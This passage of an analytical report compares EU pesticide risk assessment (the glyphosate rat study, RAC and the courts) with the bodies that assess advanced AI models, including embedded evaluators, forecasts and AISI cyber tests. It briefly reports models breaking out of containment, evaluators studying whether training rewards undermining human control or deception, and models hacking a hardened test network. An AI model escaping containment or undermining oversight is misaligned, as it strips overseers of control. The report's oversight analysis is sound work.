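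The treated rats ate, grew and survived about as well as the controls, but the researchers reported more tumours in the treated rats, including leukaemias and tumours of the skin, liver, thyroid, pancreas and bone. They diagnosed 15 leukaemias, none in the control group.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because there were nine treated rats for every control. If the treatment had no effect and the 15 cases had fallen at random among the 1,020 rats, none would have been among the 102 controls about 20 per cent of the time. The problem is plainer with the liver cancers, which occurred in ten treated rats and one control, almost the same rate. Panzacchi and colleagues pointed out that five of the ten died before 94 weeks while the control survived to the end, but one control animal is too few for a comparison. Their stronger evidence came from trend tests, which showed some tumours becoming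 more frequent as the dose rose.

BfR, which wrote the 2015 draft, reviewed the paper within weeks. In *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (2025), it conceded that there were some signs that leukaemia and myeloma rose with the dose of the two commercial products, and that the cancers' early onset might point to an effect. For glyphosate itself, it saw only one or two cases in a group and no clear relation to dose. It added that leukaemia had affected up to 6 per cent of untreated males in US National Toxicology Program studies, compared with at most 1.96 per cent, or one rat in 51, in the glyphosate groups.

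BfR also observed that earlier studies had used doses of around 1,000 milligrams without finding these effects, but it said that a difference in study design limited the comparison. Most regulatory studies start with young animals after weaning, whereas Panzacchi and colleagues designed theirs to detect harm from exposure before birth. If the earlier studies had exposed the rats in the same way, their results would be close to decisive.

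Bayer disputed the findings and alleged flaws in the methods, according to EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*.

### Questions for the authors

On 30 June 2025 the Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to assess the study. A spokesperson told reporters that if either agency confirmed that glyphosate no longer met the criteria, the Commission would "act immediately to amend or withdraw the approval". RAC was to update its 2022 opinion using the new data and all the older evidence, and EFSA was to state whether its 2023 conclusion still held.

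RAC had 15 months, starting only when the agencies had all the raw data. The dates come from EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026) and its account of the case, except for the date of RAC's conclusion, which comes from Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* (2026).

| Step | Date | Weeks since the previous step |
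|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | 30 June 2025 | |
| Agencies have the raw data | 10 October 2025 | 15 |
| Meeting with the authors in Parma | 10 December 2025 | 9 |
| Agencies' follow-up questions | 5 February 2026 | 8 |
| Institute's written answers | 27 February 2026 | 3 |
| EFSA publishes the exchange | 13 March 2026 | 2 |
| RAC's conclusion | 8 September 2026 | 26 |

Two of the authors, Daniele Mandrioli and Simona Panzacchi, attended the December meeting as hearing experts. The hardest questions were about the leukaemias. Leukaemia and lymphoma are both cancers of blood cells, but untreated rats develop them at different rates, so an assessor who mixes them up compares the treated animals with the wrong background rate. Pathologists can tell the cells apart with antibody stains or blood smears. The institute had used the stains only for lymphomas and had made no smears. It had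 diagnosed leukaemia from how the cells looked and their spread through many organs.

ECHA and EFSA replied that several kinds of lymphoma also spread through many organs, and that the international naming scheme for rodent tumours classes one of the institute's leukaemia types as a lymphoma. With only 15 cases, reclassifying a few would change the statistics. The agencies concluded that there were "reasonable doubts" about the diagnoses. The institute answered that the cancer cells had filled the blood vessels and nearly every organ, so the diagnoses did not need stains. It also said that its grouping followed the practice of the National Toxicology Program.

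An outside pathologist, Fiorella Belpoggi, had also re-examined every leukaemia without knowing which rats had received glyphosate. The agencies noted that she used to work for the institute, which saw no conflict of interest because she had left before doing the review.

The agencies also asked for the results of all the statistical tests. The institute replied that its paper reported all the significant results, "if positive". That leaves out the total number of tests, which readers need to judge how many positive results chance would produce.

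Some of the criticism was less damaging. The agencies questioned the institute's habit of preserving tissue in alcohol, but the institute could cite an earlier review by American pathologists who had found its slides good. The institute was also right that the test guidelines do not require pathologists to work blind on the first reading. It reasonably objected to the agencies expecting an academic experiment on exposure before birth to look like a company's safety test.

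### Who kept the data secret

The public could not read the manufacturers' studies in 2015, and in 2026 parts of the published exchange were also blanked out, this time at the request of the scientists who had raised the alarm. The institute gave the agencies its individual records for the rats with leukaemia and lymphoma, its unpublished data on earlier control groups, photographs of tissue and details of its rat colony, and asked them to keep all of it confidential.

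The institute had understandable reasons for some of its secrecy, such as wanting to publish its own data first. But outsiders could not check the diagnoses that the dispute depended on, and the 2019 transparency law does not help them, because its duty to publish applies to companies' applications. If secrecy undermined trust in EFSA's 2015 conclusion, it should also count against the institute's findings.

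### RAC's answer

After a public consultation in March 2026, RAC concluded on 8 September that the rat study did not change its view that glyphosate does not warrant a cancer classification. It finished about four months before its deadline. Critics learned of the conclusion before RAC had explained it, and Henderson reported that an official explanation would follow "within a few months". EFSA had not issued a statement by June 2026, but it takes its view of the hazard from RAC, so a different conclusion on cancer would be surprising.

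Until RAC publishes its reasons, nobody outside the committee can tell which argument was decisive. It may have rejected the diagnoses, or it may have accepted them and judged the increases too small and irregular. New stains on the stored tissue could resolve the first objection, but resolving the second would take a larger experiment.

### The courts

Two challenges to the 2023 renewal were before the General Court while RAC was working. In January 2024, PAN Europe and five member organisations asked the Commission to review the renewal, and it refused that September (PAN Europe's *Next step*). They then sued, and Bayer joined the case on the Commission's side. Three French groups, including Agir pour l'Environnement, sued separately. Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) describes a six-hour hearing in April 2026. On 30 October, the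 French groups were still waiting for a judgment, 26 months after filing.

A third case succeeded but has had no effect so far. The Aurelia Stiftung, a German bee-protection foundation, challenged the one-year extension of 2022, and the General Court ruled in its favour on 19 November 2025. According to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026), the judges held that the Commission may not extend approvals automatically and must check whether the manufacturers caused the delay by submitting data late or incompletely. The foundation asked the Commission to act on the judgment. In July 2026 the Commission replied that the ten-year renewal had made a review of the extension unnecessary, and in September the foundation sued again.

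The Commission's position is practical, since the extension had lapsed almost two years before the judgment. But if a later approval always settles the matter, no court can correct an unlawful extension in time, and the Commission has little reason to avoid another.

Great Britain has also postponed the expiry of its glyphosate approval, by a year to 29 December 2027. HSE's *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026) announced the new date and a 60-day consultation starting on 3 December 2026. Under a trade agreement, Great Britain expects to follow EU pesticide decisions from 1 March 2028, so a British decision made at the end of 2027 would apply for about two months.

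### Better than 2015, but not more persuasive

The procedure of 2025 and 2026 was better than that of 2015, when IARC and EFSA judged partly different sets of studies and argued about them afterwards in letters. This time the assessors first obtained the raw data, questioned the authors in person, published most of the exchange six months before RAC's conclusion and let the public comment.

The main weakness was that RAC ruled on a challenge to its own opinion. A panel of pathologists like the one that re-read the mouse kidney slides in 1986 could have provided a more independent check by examining the Ramazzini leukaemias blind, with the stains the institute had not used. According to the published questions, the institute was asked only for sample pictures.

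The critics showed little sign of changing their minds. Agir pour l'Environnement still called the renewal scientifically unfounded in October. In November the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) publicised three new analyses by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, none yet peer-reviewed. No finding on cancer could have resolved all of the opposition, because the lawsuits also concern data gaps, mixtures of chemicals and harm to bees.

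RAC reached its conclusion before the American analyses appeared. Unless the Commission makes another request or a court intervenes, the next full review will start with the manufacturers' application, which is due by December 2030. The reform of expiry dates could remove that deadline.

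## How AI expert panels and outside evaluators are set up

When RAC assessed the Ramazzini study, it could compare the results with decades of earlier experiments and apply a settled legal definition of a carcinogen. The bodies that assess advanced AI models have far fewer earlier results and settled definitions to rely on, and most are only a few years old. The one that most resembles a European scientific committee is the Scientific Panel, which the EU created under its 2024 AI Act.

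The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. When the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

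### Sixty experts and a national quota

The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Like EFSA, it chose them from applicants to an open call. They serve for two years and can serve again. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed rules, each member state, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the experts, or 48 of the 60, must come from these countries.

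Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, criticised the quota before the Commission made its choice. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) wrote that member states had pressed for it. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready to judge the most advanced models, and he wanted the Commission to look for the best researchers wherever they lived.

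The European Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 member states, plus one Icelander and one Norwegian. Forty-nine members count towards the quota, and the other 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The quota would have allowed only one more outsider. RAC, by contrast, has struggled to fill its seats.

The panel depends heavily on the institution it advises. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation and provides the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The members proposed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. After consulting the chair, the Commission also chooses the rapporteur and two contributors who carry out each task. This is close to the arrangement for food safety that the EU abandoned when it founded EFSA. One advantage, which James and colleagues would have recognised, is that the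 experts hear directly from the officials who must apply the rules. But if the AI Office were reluctant to act against a developer, the panel would have no separate agency to support it.

### From a suspicion to an alert

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the Commission.

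An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, as it does in CHMP. The regulation requires the panel to provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, an absence would count as consent.

The Commission published its draft of these rules on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The draft required a qualified majority for an alert. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that this bar was unnecessarily high, since an alert does not oblige the Commission to act. The institute wanted a simple majority,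 and the final text requires one.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert, although this period is paused if it asks for more information. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. Otherwise, it can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes, and as a last resort the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model. Before acting, the AI Office informs a board of member state representatives, but unlike with pesticides, the governments do not vote.

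The draft had set no deadline. The two-week limit answered a complaint about this by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). ICCL had also asked the Commission to publish the AI Office's decisions on the panel's requests for documents, and the Future of Life Institute wanted a public summary of every decision on an alert. The final regulation requires neither. The *Pfizer* judgment requires an institution to explain why it departs from a scientific opinion, but if the AI Office closes an alert without announcing it, hardly anyone outside will know that there was something to explain.

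### Who can see the evidence, and who can see a dissent

Panel members cannot demand documents directly from a developer. A rapporteur may ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) agree. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and it can deny access if it doubts that the experts will keep the data secure. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents.

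If the three members with access to a developer's internal test results concluded that the panel should issue an alert, the other 57 would have to vote without having seen the evidence. With only three people able to check the data, a mistake like RAC's on titanium dioxide is more likely to go unnoticed. ICCL had proposed deleting the draft's references to trade secrets, arguing that the law already binds every member to professional secrecy. The Future of Life Institute accepted limiting access to a few readers but wanted them to have more time.

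The regulation has no rule on dissent. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for business secrets and matters that touch the Union's strategic interests. It must also publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, the rules of procedure, and the conclusions of any hearings with stakeholders. The list does not mention alerts, minutes or votes. The Future of Life Institute had suggested publishing alerts without naming the model or its developer.

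An alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 could therefore look the same as a unanimous one. If the secretariat agrees, the Scientific Panel could add a rule on minority opinions, like EFSA's, to its own procedures.

So far the panel has mostly helped the AI Office gather information. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, then contributed to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, the members were still discussing the scope of their own first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

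### How the independence rule narrowed

ICCL wrote to the Commission before the draft appeared. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It concluded that officials could not manage conflicts of interest and had to eliminate them. It also warned that developers would overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing the Hopveus ruling on EMA's experts, issued six months earlier.

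The October draft said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider, meaning a company that supplies AI systems or general-purpose models. ICCL welcomed this and asked the Commission to add that any conflict of interest in an applicant's declaration would make the applicant ineligible.

The Commission instead loosened its conflict-of-interest rule. Under the final text of March 2025, experts may not have a job or contract with a provider that could affect their independence during their term of office. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) described the change as a narrowing from a blanket ban on conflicts to a requirement of independence from providers, and noted that work for a think tank no longer expressly counts against an expert.

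Suppose a researcher left an AI company in May 2025, kept shares worth €2 million and applied to the panel that September. The draft rule would have excluded her because of the shares. EFSA's rules for food companies would exclude her as long as she held them, and would also make her wait two years after leaving the job. Under the adopted rule, she would have to declare the shares and her former job, and officials would decide what to do about them.

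The declaration of interests form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers the previous five years. It asks about jobs, consultancies, advisory boards, patents, the interests of close family, and research support for the expert or the expert's institution. Investments count if they exceed €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5 per cent of the voting rights. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from particular meetings, drafting or votes.

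The Commission goes further than EFSA in two respects. Its form, unlike EFSA's, has a section on public positions, where experts must say if they have represented interests or defended an opinion in the field. The AI Office also checks applicants against public information such as their publications, whereas EFSA's random checks used no outside sources.

Zenner argued that the panel could include people with ties to AI companies, as long as enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. The best people in the field often have research grants from these companies, or contracts to attack their models in search of weaknesses. He particularly wanted outside evaluators on the panel, because they don't work for the companies that build these models but have found out what the models can do.

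That argument works for a vote of 60 people, but not for a draft written by three. It also doesn't fit the Hopveus ruling, in which one conflicted expert was enough, and a developer could cite that ruling to challenge a measure based on the panel's advice. The narrow rule therefore seems defensible for panel membership, provided that the Commission applies a much stricter one when it appoints rapporteurs and contributors. At that stage, the regulation requires the Commission only to consider possible conflicts.

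Panel member Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and began a joint pilot with OpenAI in November 2026. The rule refers to the expert's own contracts and does not mention an employer's. Excluding people like Hobbhahn would deprive the panel of some of the experience it most needs. But if one of them drafted an opinion on a company that was giving their organisation access, the company's competitors and critics could both reasonably doubt it, however fair it was. Keeping such members on the panel but off tasks that concern that company would solve most of the problem.

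### Two international panels

The AI Act's panel advises on particular models. Two other expert bodies review the research for governments in general.

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide the content. The report summarises published research and does not recommend policies.

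The authors do not vote or attach minority opinions. Where experts differ, as they do on whether people could lose control of an AI system, the authors describe the range of views and say where evidence is missing. This puts the disagreement next to the evidence, which is better than putting it in an appendix. But the authors do not usually say how many of them hold each view, and those who summarise a minority's position may not share it. By Beatty and Moore's test, only the minority could say whether the summary is fair.

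The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from any one country or organisation, UN employees cannot join, and members must disclose their interests. The Assembly approved the first list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

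The UN panel's main task is to write a yearly summary report, which the resolution requires to be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The resolution does not appear to specify how the panel should record dissent, so that depends on the working methods its members adopt. A group of 40 whose governments disagree sharply about AI will probably be tempted to publish only what everyone can accept.

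Agreement among these bodies is weaker confirmation than it may look, because their membership overlaps. Bengio, for example, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's panel. RAC's agreement with EFSA on glyphosate in 2017 had a similar weakness.

### Who tests the models

These panels mostly interpret tests run by others, usually the developers. A developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to bring them out, and how much to publish. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several policy groups and researchers told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about computing power and test results.

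Britain already has a public body with that kind of capacity, the AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers and tests leading models before and after release. It does not need the companies' money, but it needs their cooperation because it is not a regulator and cannot compel them to hand over models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. The Commission can legally compel companies to provide access to their models, but it has few staff to do so.

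Since the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators working inside the companies have been a third source of evidence. In a White House accord, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it should be able to manage without fees from the companies it assesses.

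The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use its internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can, however, require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### What a right to redact can remove

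Three weeks later, METR published a first test of these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

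METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This protects readers by showing them which conclusions they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check those conclusions. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have interpreted it differently.

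The access was still much deeper than for METR's earlier review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

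Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, and whether anyone would detect it, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee level" access. The pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

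Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and it seems to have used that right quickly. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not tell whether the models can act against users.

The table puts the same questions to the AI bodies as earlier sections put to EFSA, ECHA and EMA.

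| | AI Act Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Commission, after an open call | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's proposal | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose four organisations |
| Who is excluded | Providers' employees, and experts whose contracts with providers could affect their independence | Text lists authors' affiliations | UN employees; others disclose interests | Evaluators with shares in Anthropic | Protocols on conflicts and cooling-off periods |
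| How dissent appears | No rule in the regulation | Text describes the range of views | Apparently no rule in the resolution | METR states its own conclusions | Each organisation publishes separately |
| What the public sees | Opinions without business secrets; declarations of interests | The whole report | A yearly summary report | Findings after Anthropic's redactions | Findings after redactions and possible delay |
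| Who decides afterwards | The AI Office and the Commission | Any government that wishes to act | Any government that wishes to act | Anthropic | OpenAI |

### Beside a pesticide company's safety studies

Pesticide companies and AI developers both control the evidence at its source, but they control different parts of it. METR and Apollo write their own conclusions and can publish criticism of the company that gave them access, so they are more independent than the laboratories that pesticide companies hire.

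The pesticide system does better once the study is finished, because EFSA receives the full report and decides, subject to the courts, which parts stay confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide what is confidential in reports on their own models. Nothing in the published terms suggests that a public authority automatically receives the unredacted version.

AI companies have a better reason for secrecy than pesticide makers had, because a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws might help an attacker. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't justify withholding anything from officials or experts who are bound to secrecy. The Scientific Panel's rules already allow a rapporteur to read a developer's documents through a secure system. The AI Office could ask for the full text of an evaluator's report in the same way and judge whether each redaction was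 necessary.

Unlike pesticide companies, AI developers also have no duty to register studies before starting them, so a developer that tests a model five times can report only the most reassuring result. An evaluator could discover this if the agreed scope includes access to internal records.

The largest difference is that a general-purpose model, unlike a new pesticide, needs no approval before it goes on the EU market, so a developer can release one while its evaluators are still assessing it.

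## Expert disagreement about catastrophic AI capabilities: what carries over

Evaluators inside an AI company can find out what a model does in tests, but experts disagree, sometimes by decades, about what the results mean for people outside the company. European scientific agencies have methods for handling disagreement, but whether these help with AI depends on what the experts disagree about.

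### Forecasts decades apart

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, a large shift for three months. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines, but was somewhat more confident in them because it had improved its model and evidence.

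*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a panel's forecasts for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) in 2047. The panel gave much earlier dates for a narrower milestone, AI that can complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80 per cent success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

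Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

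The three groups contradict each other less than the dates suggest. AI could replace the software engineers at one company in 2028 and still be worse than good professionals in some occupation in 2045, because the institute's milestone depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to catch up. Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss AI's effects on society rather than either milestone.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, found that the two camps largely shared expectations for the near term and differed over the long term. EU law requires EFSA and EMA to write a joint account of their differences when they cannot agree, and this paper did so voluntarily. A government that instead took the midpoint between 2028 and 2050 would plan for the late 2030s, a date neither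 side defends.

### Hacking: from a restricted model to a beaten test

Experts can settle more questions about AI's hacking ability, because assessors can measure it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, citing its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software as the reason for limiting access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems.

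*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat Mythos as a national security risk. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. After publishing an alarmed video about Mythos, the podcast host Wiblin put the chance that the model's abilities had been overstated at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

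Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Quinn, a technology reporter, noted at the time that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

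In June the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates finding a weakness from working out how to exploit it, two abilities that the public argument had treated as one. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five).

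The review also explained why competent people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which left little room for a stronger model to score higher.

Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find weaknesses. Among 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview, records of serious weaknesses were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search for them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already run other AI tools on the code.

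On 1 December AISI answered the question it had left open in April, though with another company's models. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) concluded that the two models could compromise a more secure network without human help.

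| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78 per cent, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. But 12 runs on one network provide much weaker evidence about other networks, just as 12 beehives beside a single field provide much weaker evidence about other fields.

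Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. A setup error gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Nevertheless, AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

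A different test gave less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model solved 39 per cent of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier.

Evidence from real attacks came more slowly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

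### What kind of disagreement is it?

The people arguing about hacking disagreed in four ways, each of which has a close European parallel.

| Disagreement over | In the hacking dispute | In a European case | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Testers used two versions of Mythos Preview | IARC and EFSA used partly different glyphosate studies | Access to the same versions and records |
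| Inference | Did a better model or more money produce the surge in recorded weaknesses? | EFSA and EMA disagreed on whether a change in cell counts counts as harm from bisphenol A | A better experiment, or an agreed rule on what counts as evidence |
| The question | What a model can do with safeguards off, or what harm the public version will cause | IARC judged glyphosate's cancer hazard, while a joint WHO and UN food agency meeting judged the risk from diet | Wording the question before the assessment |
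| Burden of proof | Whether to restrict a model before anyone has shown that it would cause harm | Neonicotinoids in 2013 | A political decision, ideally in advance |

Disputes over data are the easiest to resolve. Epoch AI resolved one by asking which version each tester had used. The dispute over inference needs a controlled comparison, in which an older and a newer model search the same code for weaknesses on the same budget. There is no such control for the surge in recorded weaknesses, and the General Court discounted years of bee monitoring for the same reason.

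Disagreement over which question to answer matters most for policy. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both criteria describe a potential for harm, so the rating corresponds to a hazard classification, like the cancer category that normally ends a pesticide's approval. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the same day that the model had met the Critical threshold. Critics who cite the rating and defenders who cite the protections can both be right, because the critics are describing the hazard and the defenders are describing the risk.

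More testing won't settle who should bear the burden of proof. IAPS and the sceptics could have agreed on every benchmark score in April and still disagreed about whether governments should wait for proof of harm before acting.

Most of the argument about forecasts is over what to infer from the evidence, and here the European experience is less encouraging. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find. The two camps could still agree in advance on a result that would lead both to revise their views. For example, if blind reviewers began to accept papers by AI agents as often as papers by people, Kapoor and colleagues would have less reason to see a chasm.

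### Would the European model work for AI?

The claim that governments should assess AI models as the European agencies assess chemicals and medicines rests on five premises.

1. Assessors have agreed test methods.
2. They can observe the harm in tests.
3. The product stays the same during the review.
4. Enough independent experts exist.
5. A separate authority can refuse approval.

**Agreed test methods.** Toxicologists have used broadly the same two-year animal study for decades, whereas two models passed the Zero Energy test the first time AISI used it. Once every strong model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to compare them.

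But assessors of hacking ability do share some methods. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes jointly tested the model on the ExploitBench benchmark and published confidence intervals. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different companies' scores on another benchmark, CyScenarioBench, are comparable. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29 per cent of its tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 27 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 59 per cent.

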